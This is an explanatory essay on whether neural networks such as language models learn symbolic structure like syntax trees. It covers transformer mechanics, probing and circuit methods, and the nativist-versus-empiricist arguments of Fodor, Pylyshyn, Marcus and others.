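# Learned and built-in structure in neural networks: what probes, world-state representations and circuits show

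## Neural networks, symbols and where structure comes from

Linguists usually draw the sentence "cats chase dogs" as a tree. The sentence divides into a subject, "cats", and a verb phrase, "chase dogs", which divides into a verb and its object. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other current AI systems, holds the same sentence as lists of numbers, often thousands long. A person reading these lists cannot see a subject or an object in them.

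The tree is an example of symbolic structure, in which discrete elements are combined in an order or hierarchy that matters. Equations, logical formulas and computer programs are other examples. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of describing language and thought to the grammarian Pāṇini, around 500 BCE, and to Aristotle's logic. This approach dominated AI from about 1965 until the early 1990s, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Programs that extracted meaning from text in those years typically began by parsing it, or working out its tree. Today's strongest systems are neural networks, and most of them have no parsing step.

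### Why adding words together loses their order

A list of numbers like this is called a vector, and it can be pictured as a point in space with one coordinate for each number. Suppose that the vector for "cats" is [1, 3], the vector for "chase" is [2, 0] and the vector for "dogs" is [4, 1]. (Real vectors are far longer, with between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers in the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined.) The simplest way to get one vector for the sentence "Cats chase dogs" is to add the three, which gives [7, 4]. "Dogs chase cats" also gives [7, 4], because the order of addition doesn't change the total, so the sum preserves which words occurred but not who chased whom.

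The same loss of order would cause errors in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the general difficulty of linking each element to its role. A crude remedy is to keep one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". The network then needs a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a role, which McCoy and colleagues think a language model is unlikely to learn. Schemes that need fewer vectors combine one for the word with one for its role, using an operation other than plain addition.

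### What a neural network is and what training changes

A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the result on. A unit with inputs 1 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2 has a total of 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1. A common function replaces negative totals with zero, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were 0.2, it would pass on 1.1. The name "neural" goes back to a 1943 mathematical model of the brain cell, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the networks now used for language no longer draw on biology.

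The weights start out as random numbers, so an untrained network's output is useless. Training changes the weights. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, it goes roughly as follows:

- A program feeds the network a stretch of real text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word.
- The program compares this with the word that actually comes next and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the right word a low probability.
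- An algorithm works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in those directions.

Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a parlour game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used in his research, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. Language models are trained on a much larger scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (weights, plus constants that the units add to their totals) and was trained on more than 15 trillion words and word-pieces. Chatbots are then trained further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers, which also changes the weights.

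Much else stays fixed during training. People choose the architecture (the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the pattern of connections and the function inside each unit), the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the training text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Built-in structure is structure that a system has before it learns from its data, while learned structure is absent from the untrained network and appears through training.

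After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, and only its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change from one input to the next. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" produce different activations from the same weights. A researcher can study either the weights or the activations.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. The description here mostly follows an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

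A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network has a table with one vector for each token, called the token's embedding. These vectors are parameters, so they too start out random, and training tends to move the vectors of words with similar uses close together. The embedding of "cats" is the same wherever the word appears in a sentence, so the simplest design adds a second vector that represents the position (first, second, third). Other designs add position information at a later step.

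At this stage each token still has its own vector, so word order is preserved. The ordering problem returns when a single vector has to represent several words. Position vectors do not solve it by themselves, because the sum of three word vectors and three position vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to 96 or more in large ones. It helps to think of a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the running vector and adds something to it, twice over:

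new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

The feedforward part is a small network that processes each position separately, and only attention brings in information from other positions. Each part adds its output to the vector already at that position, so the vector after the last layer is the original embedding plus all of these outputs. This lets researchers examine what each component contributed.

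An attention head is one unit of this information-moving machinery. From the running vector at each position it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, using weights set in training. To update position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at *i* and at every earlier position *j*. The comparison multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, so vectors that point the same way score high. The head then converts the scores into proportions α that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

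output at *i* = Σ α(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*)

The result is multiplied by another set of trained weights and added to the running vector at *i*. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A head that gives high proportions to "chicken" and "road" brings information about both to the position of "it", where later layers can use that information. Each layer has several heads (the original transformer had eight per layer), and each head has its own weights, so one may link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their subjects. Designers set the number of heads and the form of the comparison, and training determines which links each head makes.

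The network scores the running vector at the last position of the last layer against every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", the token "all" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Models write whole essays and computer programs by repeating these steps.

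### Probes, interventions and circuits

The numbers inside a trained network have no labels. Single units are often hard to interpret because the same unit may respond to several things that humans would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore tend to look at whole vectors and at directions in the vector space.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains the main methods using grammatical number as an example. A language model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", but a network that went by the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would choose "is". The question is whether the network represents the subject as plural.

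A probe is a small model trained to read a property out of a network's internal vectors. For example, a researcher can run the network on sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, record the vector at a chosen layer for each sentence, and train the probe to tell singular from plural using the vector alone. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each entry in the vector by its own weight, adds the products and classifies the subject as plural if the total passes a threshold. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vector carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

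The network may still not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by editing the vector while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If they erase only the information about number and the network begins to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects, it had been relying on that information. Millière and Buckner describe a further test that starts from the network's mistakes. Suppose the network produces a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe also decodes "plural" from the vector. The researcher then shifts the vector towards "singular". If the network now produces the correct verb, the mistake probably arose because the network had represented the subject's number incorrectly.

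Interventions can also target the structure of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues use the example "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The researcher edits the vector so that "clever" modifies the object instead of the subject. The edit succeeds if the network then behaves as it would if given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Probes and interventions of this sort concern what a vector contains. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a step of the computation, along with the paths information takes between them. A circuit for agreement might include a head that copies the subject's number to the position just before the verb, and a feedforward layer that then raises the scores of plural verbs if the subject is plural. To find such a circuit, researchers can disable components, or replace their activations with those from another sentence, and see which changes disrupt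 the behaviour. They can then check whether the components they have kept are enough to produce it. Barez and colleagues warn that several mechanisms can contribute to the same behaviour, so even a circuit that passes this test may be only part of the explanation.

### The puzzle and its two readings

The networks described so far compute with weights, sums and averages. Their designers built in no syntax trees, rules of inference or algebraic variables. Yet networks of this type now write working software and prove mathematical theorems, where one misplaced symbol can ruin the result. Critics had long doubted that a network could do this unless it amounted to a symbolic system underneath. Researchers who look inside these networks report the sort of structure the critics asked for. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, list parse trees among the things that language models implicitly represent.

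Both sides can cite this finding as support because it bears on two different claims. The necessity claim is that intelligence requires structured representations and operations that respect the structure. The origin claim is that this structure must be there before learning begins, because a general learner could not acquire it. Someone who cares most about the necessity claim will conclude that structure is indispensable, since networks develop it even when nobody gives it to them. McCoy and colleagues read their own results this way. Because the networks acquired the structure through training, someone who cares most about the origin claim will conclude that neither evolution nor an engineer has to supply it in advance.

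Psychologists inferred that the human mind works with symbols partly from the way people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind, because neural networks now show similar ones. R. Thomas McCoy co-wrote both papers, and their positions conflict less than they seem to, since one concerns what is inside certain networks and the other what outward behaviour can prove. Griffiths and colleagues also leave open the possibility that networks produce the behaviour by implementing a symbolic system.

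They also point out that people wrote the training text, code and mathematics in languages and notations that are themselves symbolic systems. Even if a network starts with random weights and no grammar, it learns from material that is full of grammar.

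## What the critics claimed

Critics of neural networks have made three claims about structure. The necessity claim is that intelligence needs structure. The origin claim, which is easily confused with the first, is that a general learner cannot acquire that structure. The third claim, about engineering, is that anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine should design the structure in.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Reading English requires knowledge of the alphabet, but every reader had to learn it. People also learn arithmetic, but calculator makers build it into the circuits because that is cheaper and more reliable than training a machine to add. Similarly, someone could think that intelligence needs symbolic structure and that children learn it from experience, but still advise engineers to build it in.

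In linguistics, the best-known case for the origin claim is Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little speech to work out their grammar from it alone. The computer scientist Richard Sutton is a well-known opponent of the engineering claim. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit more computing power are the most effective in the end. Of the critics, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote most directly about neural networks.

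### Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for constituents

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed networks of simple units as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the older view, which they called Classical, that the mind works with symbols roughly as a computer does. In a Classical system, complex representations have constituents, parts whose own meanings contribute to the meaning of the whole, and the system's processes respond to a representation's form. For example, a machine might turn anything of the form "P and Q" into P, whether P is a single letter or a long formula.

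The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates constituents with the phrase "a red dog". It is easy to take the word "red" out of the phrase, but not to take the red out of a picture of a red dog, because the same part of the picture shows both the colour and the shape.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionist models had no constituents. In their simplified example, a network has one node that stands for "A and B" and another that stands for "A", and activity in one excites the other. A researcher who labels the nodes writes a label with parts, but the node itself has none, and the network would run in the same way under any labels. Their argument then goes as follows:

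- Human thought is productive, meaning that people can think indefinitely many different thoughts. It is also systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others.
- Only representations with constituents, together with processes that respond to form, explain these facts.
- A network without constituents therefore fails as a theory of thought, while a network that has them merely implements a Classical system, as the circuits of a computer implement its programs.

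People can understand sentences they have never met before. This ability, called productivity, suggests that thought uses a finite stock of parts and rules for combining them. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that unlimited combination was essential to human thought. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follow the rules of English but which most readers cannot understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and noted that people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts one clause inside another. Observation cannot easily settle the dispute, because an unlimited ability with limited memory produces much the same behaviour as a limited ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, which does not require assuming that thought is unlimited.

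Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that language and thought are systematic. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them, because each entry can be learned without the others. They argued that reasoning is systematic too. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". They expected the same of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

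The critics treated these examples as obvious and reported no measurements. Adults who have just learned something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70–90% of the time, according to a 2026 essay, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. A mind that applied symbolic rules without error would do better. But a person who had only memorised separate phrases would have no basis for handling new combinations, so the successes still need an explanation.

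**Do only constituents explain it?** Fodor and Pylyshyn considered an alternative in which a thought is a set of features. "John loves Mary" would be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient the one who is loved. The trouble starts with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which becomes:

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

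"John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have exactly the same features, so the two thoughts are represented identically. More specific features, such as one for John as the agent of loving Mary, would separate them, but with 1,000 names and 100 verbs, a system would need 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million such features to cover the simplest sentences. A system with constituents needs only 1,100 symbols and a rule for combining them.

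This is a good argument against unstructured sets of features, but a weaker argument that constituents are enough, because a symbolic system can be unsystematic too. If a grammar had a rule that allowed "John" only as a subject, its speaker would understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". The Classical explanation works only if the rules treat all noun phrases alike. In reply to a similar point about networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that somebody could build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl", but they asked what natural mechanism would ensure this. The same question applies to a systematic grammar. If evolution or learning can produce that grammar, it is at least possible that training could produce a systematic network.

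**Must a network either lack constituents or implement a Classical system?** Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had never given up structured representations, since many had tried to build them into networks. More attempts followed. By the time of *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), designers or others had offered several models as an answer to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether any of them met it.

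It is hard to define "mere implementation". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the idea with the VAX, a computer of their day. Electrical activity runs through almost the whole machine at once, yet most of its programs work one step at a time, and one can understand a program by studying its steps and ignoring the electricity. Similarly, if a network's vectors contained constituents and its processing depended on them exactly, the symbolic description would be the psychology and the network would only implement it. But a network's constituents might combine only approximately, so that the symbolic description predicts most of its behaviour but misses some of its errors. It is not obvious that such a network is a mere implementation, and their argument gives no rule for deciding.

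### Why the 1988 argument is not about learning

These premises describe what a thinking system must be like once it can think, not how it came to have its constituents. A system that acquired its constituents in training therefore satisfies them just as well as one that had them from the start. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged this in a footnote, calling Classical architecture "neutral on the Empiricism/Nativism issue". Nativists hold that much of the mind's specific structure is innate, and empiricists hold that little is.

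They also listed the options open to connectionists:

- insist that mental representations have no structure;
- accept structured representations but keep the idea that thoughts follow one another by association;
- treat networks as implementations of Classical systems;
- claim only that networks explain some mental processes, probably statistical ones.

The critics had "no principled objection" to treating networks as implementations. If a trained network turns out to contain constituents and to use them, it would count as an implementation, so their argument would still hold and the finding would in this sense support it.

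The finding would still have surprised them. They described learning in networks as statistical modelling, with weights that come to reflect how often things occur together, and they doubted that much of human thought consists of this. At the end of the paper, they contrasted statistical learning with the Rationalist idea that some learning resembles building a theory and testing it against evidence. They also wrote that there were "no serious proposals for incorporating constituent structure in Connectionist architectures". Their low expectations of training are not, however, part of their argument for constituents.

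### Fodor's argument that learning presupposes concepts

Fodor had already made a separate argument about learning in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The language of thought hypothesis is that people think in mental sentences structured like spoken ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces the idea to medieval philosophers and calls Fodor's book the watershed in its revival.

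Fodor restated the 1975 argument in 2005 at a Cognitive Science Society symposium, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. He began from the premise that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. A learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts it already has. So nobody can learn a primitive concept, one not made up of other concepts, because the learner would already need that concept to state the right hypothesis. Fodor added that most everyday concepts are primitive, and concluded that most concepts are unlearned.

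In an example from *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025), an experimenter shows people objects and says which are "daxes", using the rule that a dax is anything small or red. To find the rule, a person has to consider "small or red" as a hypothesis, which requires the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. The evidence changes how strongly they believe the hypothesis, but it does not give them those concepts. Fodor therefore called this process belief fixation, and did not think it created new concepts. Rule and Piantadosi compare the mind on this view to the programming language Python, because writing more Python code never lets a programmer express something that Python could not already express.

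In 1981 Fodor went further and argued that hardly any ordinary word expresses a concept that breaks down into simpler ones, which would make even CARBURETOR unlearned. In 2008 he also dropped the distinction between primitive and complex concepts. He argued that anyone who can form the hypothesis "these are the green or triangular things" can already think of something as green or triangular, and so already has the complex concept.

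Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also applies to neural networks. The architecture determines which combinations of weights are possible, and training only selects among them. The unit in the earlier example has weights of 0.5 and −0.2, but weights of 0.5 and 0.2 were equally possible before any training. The blog post *Fodor on concepts* (2013) expresses the general point as "no induction without a hypothesis space".

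It is hard to dispute that the possible weights of a large network include settings that represent the subject of a sentence, but this establishes very little about the origin claim. Far more settings represent nothing useful, and the network starts training from a random one. The fact that a useful setting was possible doesn't show that the network already had the structure. To be interesting, the origin claim has to be about the structure a learner starts with or the settings it can reach in practice.

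Many critics of Fodor reject the premise that learning is always hypothesis testing. Rule and Piantadosi cite the philosopher Jerry Samet, who observed that people acquire food aversions and learn to shoot a free throw without testing hypotheses, though he gave no concrete account of how concepts might form this way. Training a network looks like one possible way. The algorithm in the previous section adjusts weights to reduce the loss without ever formulating the hypothesis "the subject is plural", and a direction for plural subjects may appear as a result.

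Fodor did not think that everything unlearned was innate. At the symposium he mentioned imprinting, the process by which a young animal attaches itself to its parent, as a way to acquire something without learning it. He could answer that training a network is also acquisition without learning. But he reserved the word "learning" for cases in which the evidence is rationally connected to what the learner acquires, and training seems to fit that description. For example, a direction for plural subjects lowers the loss because English verbs agree with their subjects.

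Other critics of Fodor proposed cases of new concepts. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, argued that children acquire number concepts by connecting the counting words, which at first mean nothing to them, with their ideas of small sets. The philosopher Georges Rey replied that the children must already have been able to express these concepts in some form. In *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002), Laurence and Margolis observed that Fodor's conclusion has few supporters, but that it has "proven difficult to say exactly what's wrong" with the argument. Rule and Piantadosi respond that the human mind probably already has all the expressive power it could gain, so learning need not add any. In practice, memory and time are limited, and a learner who stores a useful combination can think thoughts that were previously out of reach.

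### Marcus's argument from copying numbers

Marcus argued for innate structure from what particular networks failed to learn. His best-known example, from the period of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), concerns the identity function, which simply returns whatever it receives. Suppose that a network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number. It should copy the number, and its training examples are all even, so they all end in 0:

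| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 0010 (two) | 0010 |
| 0110 (six) | 0110 |
| 1010 (ten) | 1010 |

Now the network receives 0111, or seven. Most people who had seen these examples would answer 0111, but the network answers 0110.

The reason lies in how the weights change. In the simplest version, every input connects directly to every output, and the learning rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

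To copy a final 1, the network needs a strong weight from the last input to the last output. But the last input is 0 in every training example, so training never changes this weight from its small random starting value. The correct value for the last output is also always 0, so training adjusts that unit's other weights and its bias until it outputs 0 for every input. The network learns to copy the other three digits, but it stores this knowledge in other weights, and nothing transfers it to the last digit. Adding a middle layer doesn't help, because the weights leading out of the last input still never change.

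The network's output is consistent with its training data, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" both fit every example. A learner needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. People have a bias towards copying that this network lacks.

A small change to the design lets the network copy 0111 correctly. Each output connects only to the input in the same position, and all four positions share a single weight and a single constant, so what the network learns from the first three digits also applies to the last. The designer has to decide that the positions share their weights, but doesn't have to build in symbols or rules. The example therefore shows that some architectures cannot learn certain generalisations from certain data, but not that a learner must start with symbols.

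Marcus's own conclusion in 2001 was similarly modest. He argued that because these networks had failed to acquire parts of symbol manipulation, there was no guarantee that any system could acquire it. He wrote that "something has to be innate", because learning requires a learning mechanism.

### Marcus's experiment with seven-month-olds

Marcus also cited evidence from infants. In 1999 he and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-olds could learn an abstract pattern and apply it to syllables they had not heard in the experiment. Each infant listened for about two minutes to a speech synthesiser producing three-syllable "sentences". Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na". There were 16 different sentences, and each occurred three times.

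The test sentences contained only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" (ABA) and "wo fe fe" (ABB). A light flashed beside the infant while a hidden loudspeaker repeated one sentence, and an observer recorded how long the infant looked towards the light. The researchers expected infants who had learned one pattern to look longer when they heard the other.

| Experiment | Patterns | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
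|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, with more carefully chosen sounds | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

The later experiments controlled for simpler explanations of the first result. Infants might have noticed a sequence of sound features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate during each consonant, so in the second experiment the features that distinguished the test syllables did not vary in the training sentences. Infants might also have noticed only that ABB contains a doubled syllable and ABA does not, so the third experiment used two patterns that both contain a doubled syllable. Knowing which syllable usually follows which could not have helped infants in any of the experiments, because the test syllables were new.

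Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", where the item can be any syllable. They also tried the task on a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. It failed for much the same reason as the network that copied even numbers. Training had adjusted separate weights for each syllable it included, so the weights for the new syllables were unchanged.

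Connectionists soon replied with networks that did better. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and it then generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that supplying the right answers in this earlier training also supplied the rule. The disagreement was about where the concept of "same" comes from, which the infant experiment does not address. Seven-month-olds have already heard months of speech and might have learned to notice repetition from it. If the result is sound, it supports the idea that infants represent abstract relations, but it is much weaker evidence that they were born able to do so.

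The result has also become less certain. In *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*, Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to replicate the study closely and to extend it. Geambașu later led a replication with 96 infants in four laboratories, which found no difference in looking time between the familiar and unfamiliar patterns.

### The exchange of 2022

In the Noema magazine essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, contrasted the nativist view that designers must build in symbolic reasoning from the outset with the empiricist view that humans and machines can learn it from experience. They attributed the nativist view to Marcus, summarising his position as "if you don't have symbolic manipulation at the start, you'll never have it". They favoured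 the empiricist view, which holds that symbols are largely cultural inventions that people learn to use for communication and cooperation.

Marcus rejected this description of him in his Noema reply. He wrote that "of course" a system could learn symbol manipulation, and that to his knowledge nobody had ever denied it. In 2001 he had called such learning unlikely, but had also written that his evidence did not guarantee innateness. His view in 2022 was that either symbol manipulation is innate, or something else innate makes it possible to acquire it.

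He also separated two questions that he thought Browning and LeCun had confused. How a system arises is a matter of development, and how it works once it has developed is a matter of computation. A system that uses both a neural network and symbols is a hybrid whatever its history, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". This is close to the distinction between the origin claim and the necessity claim. Marcus then sorted systems into three bins:

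- **Symbols installed:** the system has the full apparatus of symbol manipulation from the start, like almost all programming languages.
- **Symbols acquirable:** the system starts without symbol manipulation, but its innate learning apparatus can acquire it, given the right data and training.
- **Symbols unreachable:** the system cannot acquire the full apparatus even with adequate training.

He classed the deep learning systems of 2022, with some caveats, as systems that cannot acquire symbols. Part of his evidence was that Minerva, a large language model trained for mathematics, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. That evidence is now out of date. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and one has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for almost 90 years, as *Symbols,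 neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* reports. Their behaviour makes such models look more like systems that can acquire symbols. But the same essay attributes their success mainly to learned intuition and to the use of written equations and programs as outside tools, so behaviour alone does not show what is in the network.

The exchange itself contained a similar ambiguity. Browning and LeCun had written that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs symbolic manipulation. Marcus called this a "monumental concession" to what he and Fodor had argued. But elsewhere in the same essay, Browning and LeCun say that deep learning aims for a system that uses symbols correctly in the world, whether or not it manipulates symbols internally. Someone can accept that aim without accepting the necessity claim, which is about internal representations.

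Marcus recommended building structure in, mainly because it makes learning more efficient. His examples include LeCun's convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across different parts of an image, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins using built-in knowledge of molecular biology. These examples support building in some structure, but they are weaker support for building in symbols, since shared weights are not symbols.

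### Start-up software of unknown origin

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that machines need abilities like those that appear early in infancy if they are to learn as quickly as people do. They called the infant abilities "start-up software". Examples include expecting objects to continue to exist and not pass through one another, and understanding that other people have goals. Lake and his colleagues left open whether infants are born with these abilities or learn them early, because their argument depends on what the abilities do for later learning. A network could therefore equally well acquire them in training.

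The same discovery, that a trained network contains and uses symbolic structure, therefore bears on these positions in different ways.

| Position | Who has held it | What the discovery would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thought requires constituents and processes that respond to form | Fodor and Pylyshyn | Support, if the network is an implementation of a Classical system |
| Nobody can learn a primitive concept | Fodor | Little change: he could say that the structure was already possible, or that training is not learning |
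| Either symbol manipulation is innate, or something innate makes it acquirable | Marcus | The network belongs with the systems that can acquire symbols; the question becomes what in its design made this possible |
| Symbol manipulation is a learned ability | Browning and LeCun | Support for machines; for humans, only evidence that learning could be enough |
| Fast learning requires start-up software, whatever its origin | Lake and colleagues | Compatible, if the structure helps the network to learn new things quickly |
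| Engineers should design some structure in | Marcus | Less need for it, though built-in structure could still save data and computing power |

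## What counts as built in

Hardly anyone disputes Marcus's point that something has to be innate. Buckner (2023) points out in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that even the behaviourists, psychologists who explained behaviour by conditioning, assumed innate needs, senses and reflexes. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine said they did so "knowingly and cheerfully". The dispute is about what a learner starts with, which could be a full grammar, a wiring pattern or a set of random weights.

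### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a program has to learn which of four objects belong to a category. It is told that the red square belongs and the blue circle does not. The rules "red things belong" and "squares belong" both fit these examples, but they classify the red circle and the blue square differently. The program's choice between them therefore depends on its inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980, in a passage that Gordon and Desjardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

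No learner, however clever, can avoid having a bias or find the best one by reasoning alone. The example shows why. Each of the two remaining objects may or may not belong, which leaves four possibilities. The table gives the number of correct answers, out of two, for three learners.

| Which of the two objects belong | Learner that goes by colour | Learner that goes by shape | Learner that accepts every new object |
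|---|---|---|---|
| Only the red circle | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the blue square | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

All three do as well on average as a coin toss. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, extend this result to learning in general. If every possible pattern of answers counts equally, and the measure of error meets some common conditions, all learners have the same average error on unseen cases. Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on held-back data, but Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that this too amounts to a bias towards some possibilities over others.

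Some learners still do better than others in practice, despite the theorems. With 100 unseen objects there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, and almost all look like coin tosses. A learner that expects regularities does badly on most of these patterns but well in a world that has regularities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, see the valid lesson as being that any procedure that works from data alone must contain some bias. They argue that standard learning algorithms can still be justified relative to a model, meaning a set of assumptions that the user supplies.

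A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, its starting weights and the rule for changing them. Every learner has a bias, so the mere presence of one in a network doesn't support nativism. What the bias favours and how specific it is matter more.

### Content, architecture and timing

In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), the psychologist Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues distinguished three ways in which something can be innate. Applied to an artificial network, they are:

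- **Content:** the starting weights already represent something. For example, an engineer might set them by hand so that one unit detects plural subjects.
- **Architecture:** the design fixes the kinds of unit, their number and how they connect.
- **Timing:** the design fixes when things happen, such as the order of the training examples or how much the weights can change at each stage.

Elman and his colleagues thought innate content was rare in the parts of the brain responsible for higher thought, and that architecture and timing guided what people learn. Language models normally start with random weights, so they have no innate content in this sense. Whatever helps them acquire grammar must come from the architecture, the timing or the data.

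Architecture can still be more or less specific. Buckner's example of a domain-specific mechanism is one that only flies can trigger and that only controls the darting of a tongue. He contrasts it with a domain-general memory that can store any experience. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, describes the whole dispute in these terms, with both sides accepting that people have innate learning systems, but nativists expecting many domain-specific ones and empiricists a few general ones. The difference is a matter of degree. Some nativists list innate systems for disease, kinship and dominance, while others posit only a handful of broad concepts such as OBJECT, AGENT and NUMBER.

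Marcus has described empiricism more harshly. He wrote cognition as a function of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience, and said that an empiricist would set the formats and innate knowledge to zero and keep the algorithms minimal. Buckner replies that few empiricists ever held this view. John Locke and David Hume denied innate ideas but assumed innate faculties such as memory and imagination. Buckner's own empiricism holds that the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions".

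What counts as built in affects which AI systems count as empiricist. In 2017, DeepMind described one of its Go programs as learning from a blank slate. Marcus objected that the program's designers had supplied its method for searching through possible moves and had adjusted some of its settings to the game. Buckner thinks the search method is compatible with empiricism because it works in many other domains, but finds the settings "more suspect".

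Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, uses a stricter definition, under which a system is empiricist only if all the features of its initial state are domain-general. He also asks two separate questions, whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI and whether it is the most practical one. He answers no to both questions, which correspond closely to the origin claim and the engineering claim. On the first, he argues that nativists often reason from how little evidence children have, and that AI systems can have far more.

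### Innateness as what learning does not explain

People learn some things everywhere, which is a problem for the common idea that a trait is innate if it develops in almost any environment. Practically everyone comes to believe that water is wet, and *Innateness*, by Gross and Rey, gives the similar example of a person's belief that she has a nose. Likewise, a structure that appears in every language model, whatever text it is trained on, might be learned from something all text has in common.

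The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed a different account in *Nativism in Cognitive Science* (2002). A mental structure is innate if a correct psychological theory includes it but no such theory explains how it was acquired, though biology may explain this. The belief that water is wet is not innate on this account, because a psychologist can explain how people learn it.

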